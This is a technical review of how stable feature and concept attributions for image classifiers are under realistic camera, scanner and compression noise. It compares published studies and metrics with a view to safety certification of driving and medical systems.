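| Top-1 overlap | 0% | 0% |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 |

The relevant row depends on the manufacturer's claim. If the claim is that $x_1$ matters more than $x_2$, the reversal in rank refutes it for both methods. If the claim is that the two features matter about equally, the Shapley values support it at both inputs.

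A change of rank also means little if the original ranks were arbitrary. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method many times on the same input and record the spread of each feature's score. They measure the distance between two features' spreads on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that all lie at least a chosen distance apart. In the $\max$ example, estimating the Shapley values from 100 random orders puts the two features about 0.15 apart, assuming normally distributed errors. Reaching a distance of 0.9 would take about 17,500 orders. The measure covers only sampling error, so a plain gradient, which involves no sampling, counts as perfectly stable even if it reacts strongly to input noise.

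### When the prediction changes too

If noise changes a model's prediction from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the heatmap should change too, because it now explains a different prediction. A test that counts this change as instability penalizes an explanation for correctly following the model. Bhatt and colleagues therefore compare explanations only for inputs with the same model output. This rule is clear for class labels, but a continuous output almost never stays exactly the same, so the tester has to set a tolerance.

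A stability score can also mislead if it leaves out the cases where the prediction changed without counting them. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added uniform noise of up to ±0.05 to the pixel values of one image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At ±0.06 it misclassified 85%. A stability score based on the remaining 15% would describe only a small, unrepresentative share of the noisy copies. The share of changed predictions should be reported next to the score, and may matter more to a safety assessor.

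An unchanged class does not mean that the model worked in the same way. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a small network on points arranged in circles and found neighbouring inputs with the same predicted class but very different internal activations. Some of these activations resembled those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ in such cases, and they propose three relative measures of the form

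$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}\qquad\text{with the same predicted class for } x \text{ and } x'$$

The division by $h(x)$ is done feature by feature. $D$ is the relative change in the input for relative input stability, and the relative change in the internal activations for relative representation stability. For relative output stability, $D$ is the absolute change in the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. A small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the names, higher values mean lower stability.

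In the $\max$ example, the Shapley values change by 2.8% in this sense and the input by 1.4%, so the input-based ratio is 2.0. The network's two internal activations, $x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, go from (0.99, 0.01) to (1.00, 0). The second changes by 100%, so the representation-based ratio is only 0.028. The output does not change, so the output-based ratio depends entirely on the choice of $\epsilon_{\min}$. It is 28 for $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.001$ and 2,800 for $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.00001$. For the gradient, all three ratios are undefined because one of its scores is 0. Grad-CAM heatmaps have the same problem because they often contain zeros.

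### Similar inputs according to the model

Kiourti and colleagues go further and change the definition of a similar input. They count $x'$ as similar to $x$ only if the logit $F_y$ of the predicted class $y$ also stays close:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(x')|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\rho$$

Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and those of similar inputs, so a lower value means a more stable explanation. To find such inputs, they train a separate image generator for each test image, using about 1,500 copies of it. This takes 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

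The proposed measure is meant to reflect the attribution method, not how well the network was trained. In a test on three image datasets, it ranked the attribution methods in the same order for accurate networks and deliberately undertrained ones. With ordinary sensitivity, the order changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Integrated Gradients ranked last for the accurate network and fourth for the undertrained one.

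A constant order helps someone choose a method, but it does not prove that the order is right. The limit on the output can also be loose. Kiourti and colleagues illustrate their method with $\delta = 5$, and if one logit falls by 5 while the others stay the same, a probability of 99.9% drops to 87%. The new definition also does not improve the gradient's result in the $\max$ example, because both inputs have an output of exactly 1.00 and therefore count as similar.

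Separating the explanation method from the network has limited value for certification, because the product contains both and must also process noisy images whose logits have changed. An assessor would learn more from two results for the same realistic noise, one for all images that keep their class and one for only those whose logits also barely change. Explanations that change only when the logits do may be following the model, but this cannot account for explanations that change just as much when the logits barely move.

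### A reliability index with four axioms

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extend the question beyond input noise. They propose four axioms for a reliable explanation:

1. It changes little under small, non-adversarial changes to the input.
2. It does not depend on whether the data contain the same information twice, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.
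3. It changes smoothly when developers update the model slightly.
4. Its average over a population changes little when the population shifts slightly.

For each kind of change they compute the drift $\Delta$, which is the average distance between the old and new explanations (for the fourth axiom, the distance between the two population averages). They convert it into an Explanation Reliability Index:

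$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

A value of 1 means no drift. Another version compares explanations at successive moments in a time series. Keeping the components separate is useful for certification, because a noise test cannot show how retraining affects explanations.

However, the index is hard to use as a pass mark because, with ordinary distances, its value depends on the units of the output. The gradient in the $\max$ example has a drift of 0.34 under the noise above, which gives an index of 0.75. Expressing the model's output as a percentage raises the drift to 34 and lowers the index to 0.03. Cosine distance avoids this problem because it compares only the direction of two explanations. Sengupta and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed much the same across three distances, so using the index to compare methods is safer than relying on its absolute value.

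Their published results also contain anomalies. On all three datasets in their main comparison, random attributions drifted less over time than Integrated Gradients; for electricity demand in Norway, the drift was 0.006 compared with 0.949. One value for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. Their own method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction, so that figure is not a measurement. The noise component did rate random attributions as less stable, with a drift of about 7 on brain-wave recordings compared with 1 for Integrated Gradients, but the table as a whole is a poor basis for choosing a method.

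### Good scores for bad explanations

A method that produces the same heatmap for every image gets a perfect score on every metric above. Yeh and colleagues prove that a constant explanation is optimal for maximum sensitivity, and *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) concludes that sensitivity should never be the only measure. When Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant explanation, it scored 1.00 on their index of stability over time, but a simple model that used only its top-ranked features predicted nothing. The gradient multiplied by the input scored only 0.21, yet its top features accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome. Stability should therefore be measured together with fidelity. A simple first check is to compute the same stability metric between explanations of unrelated images. If those agree almost as well as explanations of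 an image and its noisy copy, the stability score is not very informative.

Normalisation can also change the result. Yeh and colleagues scale every explanation to length 1 before comparing, which makes methods with different units comparable but hides any change in overall strength, so the measured sensitivity is zero if all scores double. Without scaling, a method can look stable because its numbers are small, as ERIG did.

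An average can hide rare but complete reversals. For example, with the same noise as before, the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1.00, 0.95) flips in about 1 in 5,000 readings, so its average sensitivity is only 0.0003, even though each flip moves the attribution entirely to the other feature. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the maximum too, especially when the stakes are high.

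That maximum is usually estimated as the largest change found in a random sample. Yeh and colleagues draw 50 random points per image. In the example just given, 50 noisy readings would not include the flip 99% of the time. A deliberate search would find it easily but would not show how rare it is. Estimating that requires many samples of realistic noise. If 50 independent samples contain no large shift, that rules out only rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% requires about 3,000 samples with no large shift.

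### What a reproducible test must state

Two laboratories testing the same network can reach opposite conclusions if they differ in any of these choices. Even choices that look too minor to report can matter. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that changing only the random seed can change an explanation, and that the average accuracy scores researchers usually publish do not show this change. The table lists what a test report needs, with invented entries for the stop-sign network.

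| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise type and level | Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, matched to the production camera |
| Input population | 3,000 stop-sign images, drawn at random from recordings on German public roads; one noisy copy of each |
| Method settings | Integrated Gradients for the "stop sign" score, black baseline, 200 steps; for sampling methods, also the seeds, the number of samples and the spread over repeated runs |
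| Metric | Overlap of the top 5% of pixels, ranked by absolute score; chance level 5% |
| Summary | Average, lowest value, and share of images with an overlap below 50%, with a confidence interval |
| Changed predictions | Number of images that change class, with their overlap reported separately |
| Comparison values | Overlap between explanations of different images |

The tester also has to fix the metric and the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise, with the $\max$ function, they could raise the reported overlap for the same pair of explanations from 0% to 100% by changing $k$ from 1 to 2.

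## How far do feature attributions move under realistic noise?

Realistic noise changes most pixel-level heatmaps substantially, even when the predicted class stays the same. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps change less on most networks, but part of this advantage comes from how researchers measure stability. Many published tests use more noise than a working camera or scanner produces.

### Photographs that keep their predicted class

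*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling gradients) on about 70,000 images. The images came from ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), COCO (everyday scenes with several objects) and CIFAR-10 (enlarged sevenfold). Three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) classified them.

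Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied five changes to each image: a rotation by 15°, a shift by 20 pixels, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and JPEG compression at quality 40. They compared the heatmaps only if the predicted class stayed the same. The table shows their ImageNet results, averaged over networks and changes. They rescaled the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, but the table gives it on the usual scale of −1 to 1. The table also gives the approximate share of the 100 highest scores that stayed in the top 100, calculated from their IoU.

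| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 11% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 7% |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 13% |

Integrated Gradients scores kept little of their original order, with a rank correlation of 0.21, although an SSIM of 0.71 makes the method look fairly stable. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score in all 12 combinations of network and dataset.

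Heatmaps scored lower on average under geometric changes (rotation and shift) than under changes in brightness and noise, 0.50 compared with 0.56. Part of that gap comes from the measurement. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared the heatmaps from before and after each change position by position, without first undoing the rotation or shift, so a heatmap that followed a dog perfectly as the picture turned would still score lower.

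The published figures for unchanged predictions cannot all be right. The highest share of predictions that stayed the same in any combination of network and dataset was 88.1% under rotation, 94.4% under noise, 11.7% under compression, 9.0% under brightening and 0.6% under the shift. Even if ImageNet had reached all five, its average would be 41%, but the paper reports 63%. The paper also gives 553 as the smallest number of image pairs in any condition, although the lowest shares round to 0.0%, which would be fewer than 20 of 40,000 images. The number of images supporting each result is therefore unclear. This weakens the comparison between kinds of noise more than the comparison between methods, since all four methods explained the same set of images with unchanged predictions.

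### Variants of Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is one of a family of methods called class activation maps, which all combine the grids from a late layer but weight them differently. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these methods on ResNet-50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer, using 1,000 images from each of five datasets, including one of skin lesion photographs. The natural disturbances were Gaussian, salt-and-pepper, Poisson and speckle noise, Gaussian blur, motion blur and JPEG compression.

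They divided each image into patches, ranked the patches by average heatmap intensity, and compared the rankings before and after the disturbance. Their score is consistency multiplied by responsiveness. Consistency is the median overlap between the rankings when the class stays the same. Responsiveness is how well the overlap indicates whether the class has changed, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

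For Gaussian noise on ImageNet with ResNet-50, the scores were:

| Method | Consistency × responsiveness |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 |
| HiResCAM | 0.344 |
| XGradCAM | 0.236 |
| EigenCAM | 0.215 |
| AblationCAM | 0.210 |

The top four places were the same for all four networks. However, Sarkar and colleagues publish only the product of consistency and responsiveness, so an assessor cannot see the two values separately. A score of 0.42 could mean a consistency of 0.84 with responsiveness no better than guessing, or a consistency of 0.60 with a responsiveness of 0.70.

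The numbers are also internally inconsistent. EigenCAM uses the main pattern in the activations and ignores the predicted class, and its heatmaps hardly change in the published examples. It should therefore have near-perfect consistency and chance-level responsiveness, which would give a score close to 0.5, but its listed score is 0.215. The lowest level of motion blur uses a one-pixel kernel, which leaves the image unchanged. Consistency should then be 1, and responsiveness cannot be computed because no prediction changes, but the table lists 0.384 for Grad-CAM. Medium and high noise have identical scores throughout. When Sarkar and colleagues divided the images with a different algorithm, all 48 scores fell by exactly 0.001, which is very unlikely for real measurements.

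These scores should not go into a safety case. The finding that Grad-CAM++ is steadier than Grad-CAM needs support from other experiments.

### Medical images under natural corruption

Some of that support comes from Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested ten attribution methods on photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children, and retinal scans, all at 224 × 224 pixels. They applied eight of the methods to four convolutional networks and the other two to four vision transformers. For natural corruption, they altered every test image by reducing its contrast, applying JPEG compression or adding speckle noise.

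Each cell in the table gives the SSIM between heatmaps of the skin images before and after corruption, first for Grad-CAM++ and then for SmoothGrad.

| Network | Reduced contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.61 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.58 |
| VGG16 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
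| ConvNeXt | 0.58 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.81 |

Grad-CAM++ is clearly ahead on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and SmoothGrad is clearly ahead on ConvNeXt. The order on VGG16 depends on the corruption. Anyone who tested only ResNet-50 would choose the wrong method for ConvNeXt, at least by this metric.

Reduced contrast gives the cleanest evidence, because it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only from 91% to 90%. JPEG compression lowered it to 77% and speckle noise to 73%, so at least 14% and 18% of the predictions changed, respectively. Repetto and colleagues do not say that they removed the images with changed predictions from the natural-corruption results. Some of the movement in the last two columns may therefore have occurred because the heatmaps correctly changed with the prediction.

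Other metrics give different winners. By straight-line distance between heatmaps, SmoothGrad is ahead in 11 of the 12 cells. That is probably because Grad-CAM++ produces broad bright areas, which add up to a large distance when they shift, while SmoothGrad's bright pixels are sparse. Repetto and colleagues also propose a measure of spatial agreement. It smooths both heatmaps over 3 × 3 pixels, scales each to add up to 1, and computes

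$$\rho = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(D_a \,\|\, D_b)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions $D_a$ and $D_b$ are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. By this measure Grad-CAM++ wins in all 12 cells, with values from 0.71 to 0.94, against 0.51 to 0.77 for SmoothGrad.

However, unrelated heatmaps can also score high on this measure. If the values in two heatmaps were independent and exponentially distributed, $\rho$ would be about 0.72 before smoothing and higher after it. The true chance level depends on the heatmaps, and Repetto and colleagues do not report the agreement between explanations of different images.

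The ranking of the two transformer methods, AttnLRP and LibraGrad, also depends on the similarity measure. AttnLRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer and assigns it to pixels. LibraGrad changes how gradients flow back through a transformer, and Repetto and colleagues combined it with Grad-CAM++. On the skin images, LibraGrad had higher spatial agreement in all 12 combinations of network and corruption, but AttnLRP had higher SSIM in nine of them. For the standard vision transformer under JPEG compression, LibraGrad's spatial agreement was 0.79, but its SSIM was only 0.42.

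### Deliberate manipulation of the same images

Repetto and colleagues also searched for changes that would lower the scores of the most important pixels while keeping the predicted class. They could change each pixel value by at most 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. They attacked 100 images per method, with up to 100 steps each.

For ResNet-50 on the skin images, the SSIM fell to 0.28 for Integrated Gradients, 0.29 for the plain gradient, 0.53 for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and 0.62 for SmoothGrad. The SSIM for Grad-CAM++ had been 0.95 on the same network under reduced contrast. On ConvNeXt, the SSIM for Grad-CAM++ fell to 0.23 under attack.

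On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.62 under attack and 0.61 or 0.62 under each of the three natural corruptions. Such different input changes are unlikely to alter an explanation equally. Sampling error is a likely reason for the similar scores, since SmoothGrad averages over new random noisy copies of the input each time it runs. If sampling error accounts for most of the measured change, SmoothGrad is more stable against input noise than these scores suggest, and averaging over more copies would raise them.

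Natural corruption can move attributions further than a worst-case attack limited to small pixel changes. AttnLRP on the standard vision transformer kept an SSIM of 0.95 under attack but fell to 0.87 under reduced contrast, even though the reduced contrast lowered the network's accuracy only from 93% to 92%. Reducing contrast can change pixel values by far more than 2, the attack's limit. A manufacturer who tests only tiny worst-case perturbations could therefore miss larger attribution changes that occur in normal use.

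### Does low resolution make Grad-CAM look stable?

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest, but did not test, that Grad-CAM's coarse grid filters out small changes before they reach the heatmap. In ResNet-50, the grid has 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224-pixel image, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

Suppose a heatmap consists of a pattern with variance 1, which stays the same under noise, and a random part with variance $v$, which changes independently in every pixel. If the pattern is constant within blocks of $m$ pixels, averaging over those blocks raises the correlation between the two heatmaps:

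$$\text{before: } \frac{1}{1+v} \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{1}{1+v/m}$$

Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.21 on ImageNet. Treating this as an ordinary correlation gives a ratio of noise variance to signal variance of $v \approx 3.8$. Averaging over 1,024 pixels, the size of one Grad-CAM cell, would raise the correlation to 0.996. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring pixels do not vary independently, but the difference in resolution alone could explain most of the gap between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which had a correlation of 0.93.

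Coarseness also reduces the penalty for misaligned heatmaps. A 20-pixel shift is less than the width of one cell. A 15° rotation moves a point 112 pixels from the centre by 29 pixels, so every point within the largest circle that fits in the image moves by less than one cell. Grad-CAM's heatmap changes only gradually over such distances, while a pixel-level heatmap can stop matching entirely.

Low resolution is not enough to make an explanation stable, however. LIME used about 100 patches per image in the same experiment and had the lowest overall score. On ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the following average sensitivities, measured on 200 images:

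| Method | What it scores | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | single pixels | 0.922 |
| KernelSHAP | 80 patches | 0.650 |
| SmoothGrad | single pixels | 0.468 |
| AttnLRP | single pixels | 0.342 |
| LRP-γ, a related method | single pixels | 0.218 |

KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, moved about three times as much as LRP-γ despite its much coarser heatmaps. Sampling error probably explains part of the movement of both LIME and KernelSHAP. With LIME, noise can also shift the patch boundaries.

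Comparing Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 is a better test of whether resolution explains stability, because Grad-CAM involves no sampling. Both models have a 7 × 7 grid in their last layer for images of this size. Yet when Repetto and colleagues reduced the contrast of the skin images, plain Grad-CAM had an SSIM of 0.92 on ResNet-50 and only 0.60 on ConvNeXt, a difference that resolution cannot explain. Pixel-level methods can also be as stable as coarse ones. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a gradient method adapted to resist noise had a maximum sensitivity of 0.278 on VGG-16, compared with 0.314 for Grad-CAM++.

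Averaging the Integrated Gradients heatmaps over the same 7 × 7 cells before comparing them would show whether resolution causes the gap to Grad-CAM. If it does, the gap would disappear.

Even if resolution is the cause, the coarse heatmap does stay in roughly the same place, but it can only support claims about large regions. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each of the heatmap's seven columns spans 5 cm. A stable Grad-CAM heatmap could therefore support the claim that the network used the upper left lung, but not that it used a 1 cm nodule and ignored the rib beside it.

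### Rankings that repeat and rankings that reverse

Sarkar and colleagues and Repetto and colleagues both found that Grad-CAM++ moved less than Grad-CAM. Most of the evidence comes from Repetto and colleagues. On their skin images under natural corruption, Grad-CAM++ had higher spatial agreement in all 12 combinations of network and corruption, and higher SSIM in 11. The advantage did not hold under deliberate manipulation. On ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM scored 0.33 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.23.

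SmoothGrad also moved less than the plain gradient on ViT-B/16 and, under attack, on the medical images. This is consistent with the curvature argument, since averaging over nearby inputs smooths out a gradient that changes direction quickly.

The studies disagree about which networks give the most stable Grad-CAM attributions. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found Grad-CAM most stable on ConvNeXt and least stable on ResNet-50, while Repetto and colleagues found the reverse on skin images. The studies used different ConvNeXt sizes, images and training, so their results need not contradict each other. The first result is also doubtful because the reported Grad-CAM scores for individual networks on ImageNet range from 0.790 to 0.829, but their reported average is 0.722, lower than any of them.

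Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of method matters about twice as much as the choice of network, based on a gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients and a reported largest gap of 0.09 between networks. Their averages imply a larger gap between networks. Integrated Gradients scored 0.546 on COCO with the vision transformer and 0.444 on average over the four networks. If that average weights the networks equally, the other three average 0.410, so the largest gap is at least 0.136.

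In the medical results, the choice of network affected stability about as much as the choice of attribution method. Under reduced contrast, the SSIM of Grad-CAM++ differed by 0.37 between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, while on ResNet-50 the SSIM differed by 0.33 between Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad. A stability result for one network therefore does not carry over to another, even with the same attribution method.

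A method's settings can matter as much as either. *Playing the Network Backward* reports an average sensitivity of 0.120 for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind LRP-γ and AttnLRP. After its developers tuned it to concentrate on the labelled object, the figure rose to 0.494, although the network and the basic rule for passing scores backwards stayed the same.

### Noise levels in real cameras and scanners

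Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe their Gaussian noise as approximating a camera in low light, but they cite no measurements. Physics gives a rough check. Light arrives in random bursts of photons, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average has random variation of about $\sqrt{N}$, or $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its signal. Noise equal to a fraction $\sigma$ of the brightest value therefore corresponds to

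$$N = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

electrons in the brightest pixels, ignoring electronic noise and the camera's own processing.

| Experiment | Standard deviation, 0–255 scale | Electrons in the brightest pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues, low | 6 | 2,000 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, medium | 20 | 167 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, high | 26 | 100 |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | 38 | 44 |

Camera pixels typically hold thousands of electrons or more in good light. Only the lowest of these four noise levels is plausible for ordinary use, and the others resemble a very dark scene without noise reduction. Shrinking a photograph lowers the noise further. A tenfold reduction in each direction averages 100 pixels into one, which divides independent noise by ten.

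The compression tests are also mostly severe. JPEG quality 80, the mildest level in Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, is common for photographs on the web, while quality 10 leaves visible blocks. The medical tests used a published set of simulated corruptions. Their JPEG and speckle settings reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on skin images by 14 and 18 percentage points, respectively, and a manufacturer would normally have to exclude such degraded images from the device's intended use. The contrast setting is more plausible, since it barely affected accuracy.

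The type of noise also has to fit the device. Speckle arises when coherent waves, such as laser light or ultrasound, interfere, so it is realistic for the retinal scans, which come from optical coherence tomography, but not for X-rays or ordinary photographs of skin. Repetto and colleagues found the same broad pattern on the retinal scans and chest X-rays for convolutional networks under natural corruption. Grad-CAM++ did best on spatial agreement and SSIM, and SmoothGrad did best on distance.

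None of these three teams matched its noise to measurements from a particular device. The radiation-dose tests by Lago and colleagues came closer. Calibration can be simple for a camera, because the manufacturer can photograph a still scene many times and compute a heatmap for each frame to measure how far the heatmaps move under the camera's real noise. For X-rays, a test object can replace the patient, who should not receive extra radiation just for a repeat image.

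### Road scenes

All the experiments above tested attributions for image classifiers, which give one answer for the whole image. A vehicle's perception system usually has to locate several objects or label every pixel, so the results do not transfer directly. The test images closest to driving scenes come from COCO, and some of them show cars, traffic lights and stop signs. Grad-CAM's overall score on COCO was 0.67, compared with 0.72 on ImageNet. But Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave the networks a new output layer for COCO's 80 categories and did not train them on COCO. The heatmaps therefore probably explain arbitrary outputs, and the COCO result is very weak evidence about a trained detector.

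The rule about unchanged predictions is also harder to apply to an object detector, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Noise can shift a box, lower its confidence or remove it, so the tester has to decide when two boxes count as the same prediction. If a box of 20 × 20 pixels around a distant stop sign shifts sideways by 4 pixels, its IoU with the original box is 0.67, so the tester would discard this case at a threshold of 0.7 but keep it at 0.5. For a network that labels every pixel, the tester has to choose which region's score to explain and how many of that region's labels may change.

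Small objects make the resolution problem worse. If one cell of the heatmap covers 32 × 32 pixels, the distant sign and part of its pole fit inside it. The heatmap could stay perfectly stable under camera noise without showing whether the network used the lettering or the pole. A finer layer would give smaller cells, but the stability measured at the last layer might not hold there.

Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones, unlike the uniform contrast reduction in the medical tests. In a standard model, an object at distance $d$ keeps a fraction $e^{-3d/V}$ of its contrast, where $V$ is the visibility. With a visibility of 200 metres, a sign 50 metres away keeps 47% of its contrast and one 150 metres away keeps 11%. A heatmap may therefore move from distant objects to near ones, which a test with uniform contrast reduction cannot reveal. A realistic test would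 need the distance to each object, or recordings of the same road in clear weather and in fog.

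## Are concept attributions more stable than feature attributions?

The evidence does not show that concept attributions are more stable than feature attributions. None of the studies below compares concept scores with heatmaps on the same network under the same realistic noise. In theory, a concept score can change much less than a heatmap under pixel noise if the concept strongly influences the output. However, the score also depends on the example images and network layer that the analyst chooses, and a different choice can reverse the score even if the input stays the same.

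### From example images to a score

The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed for networks that are already trained. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the analyst

1. collects images of striped things and a set of random images,
2. runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer,
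3. trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and takes the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side (the concept activation vector, or CAV),
4. computes, for each zebra image $x$, how fast the zebra score $h$ rises as the activations $a(x)$ move along $v$.

The result of the last step is a directional derivative, and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which it is positive:

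$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x))\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means that more "stripedness" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra image. Near 0, it almost never does, and near 0.5, it has no consistent effect.

Because $S$ contains a gradient, it has the same problems as the gradient. Suppose a layer has two activations, the output is $\max(a_1, a_2)$ and the CAV is $v = (0.8, -0.6)$. An image with $a_1 > a_2$ has the gradient (1, 0), so $S = 0.8$. An image with $a_2 > a_1$ has $S = -0.6$. If a class has five images, three with positive $S$ and two with negative $S$, its TCAV score is 0.6. If noise moves one of the three from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but $S$ changes sign and the TCAV score drops to 0.4, so the concept now appears to count against the class instead of for it.

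### Noise in the explained image

Real classes have more than five images, which makes the TCAV score more stable. Suppose that noise makes the sign of $S$ equally likely to be positive or negative for 200 images in a class of 1,000. If the noise is independent from image to image, the score has a standard deviation of only 0.007. But the score describes the whole class, and a doctor looking at one scan needs $S$ for that scan. Averaging over the class does not make that value more stable.

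For a single image, concept scores may be more stable than gradients because noise spreads over many directions and a concept is only one of them. If noise changes the gradient by a vector of length $r$ that is equally likely to point in any direction in a layer with $d$ activations, the concept score $S$ typically changes by only $r/\sqrt d$. But $S$ is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the CAV, so its relative change is smaller than the gradient's only if that cosine is larger than $1/\sqrt d$, which is about what a random direction would have.

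In a layer with 2,048 activations, noise that changes the gradient by half its length changes $S$ by about 6% for a concept with a cosine of 0.2. For a concept with a cosine of 0.01, the same noise flips the sign of $S$ in about 18% of noisy copies. The averaging therefore protects strong concepts well against this kind of noise, but not weak ones. It also doesn't protect against noise that acts on the concept directly. For example, motion blur can remove stripes, in which case the score for "striped" should change.

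Few studies have measured this effect. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) tested explanations based on concept relevance under Gaussian noise and rotation. The network reacted strongly to a low-level change that didn't alter the image's content, and the paper suggests that concept-based reasoning becomes less certain under noise. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) proposes an audit that alters selected regions of an image and measures how much each concept's response changes. This audit would suit a safety assessment better than a class-level score, as long as the altered regions resemble what a camera or scanner would produce.

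### The choice of examples

Far more is known about the variation that comes from the random images in step 1. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV and the variance of $S$ for one input both fall in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image–text models agreed with this. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ rose, and they warn that the score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

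They blame borderline inputs, whose $S$ is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV flips the sign of $S$ for these inputs, and because all images share the same CAV, the signs can flip together. In the class of 1,000, if all 200 borderline images flipped together, the standard deviation of the score would be 0.1 instead of 0.007. If no image has a derivative of exactly zero, the variance must eventually fall as $N$ grows. But their experiments stopped at $N = 300$, and an analyst using a similar $N$ should expect the plateau.

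Kim and colleagues knew that a CAV trained on meaningless images still yields a score, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and accept a concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. This guards against chance results but gives little information about any single run. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs easily passes this test, although about 42% of the runs give a score below 0.5.

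Two proposals aim to make the score itself steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images into several batches, training one CAV on each and averaging the scores. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) use all the images for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no sign with a smooth function $\Phi(\alpha S)$, the cumulative normal distribution, so that a derivative near zero counts as about one half. The table compares what their statistical model implies for one image under α-TCAV and under averaging over five batches. A "neutral" concept has no true influence, and a "clear" one has a derivative two standard errors above zero.

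| Score | Standard deviation, neutral concept | Average, clear concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, one CAV | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Average of five signs | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Smooth, set to match that average | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Smooth, set to give a probability | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Both proposals gain stability partly by pulling the scores of real concepts towards 0.5. Of the two versions that average 0.81, the smooth one is more stable, which supports Schnoor and colleagues. But if the number of batches stays at five, using more images improves none of the values for the neutral concept. Smoothing also cannot remove the kink in the five-image example, where the derivative jumps from 0.8 to −0.6 without taking values near zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the score still falls from 0.58 to 0.48.

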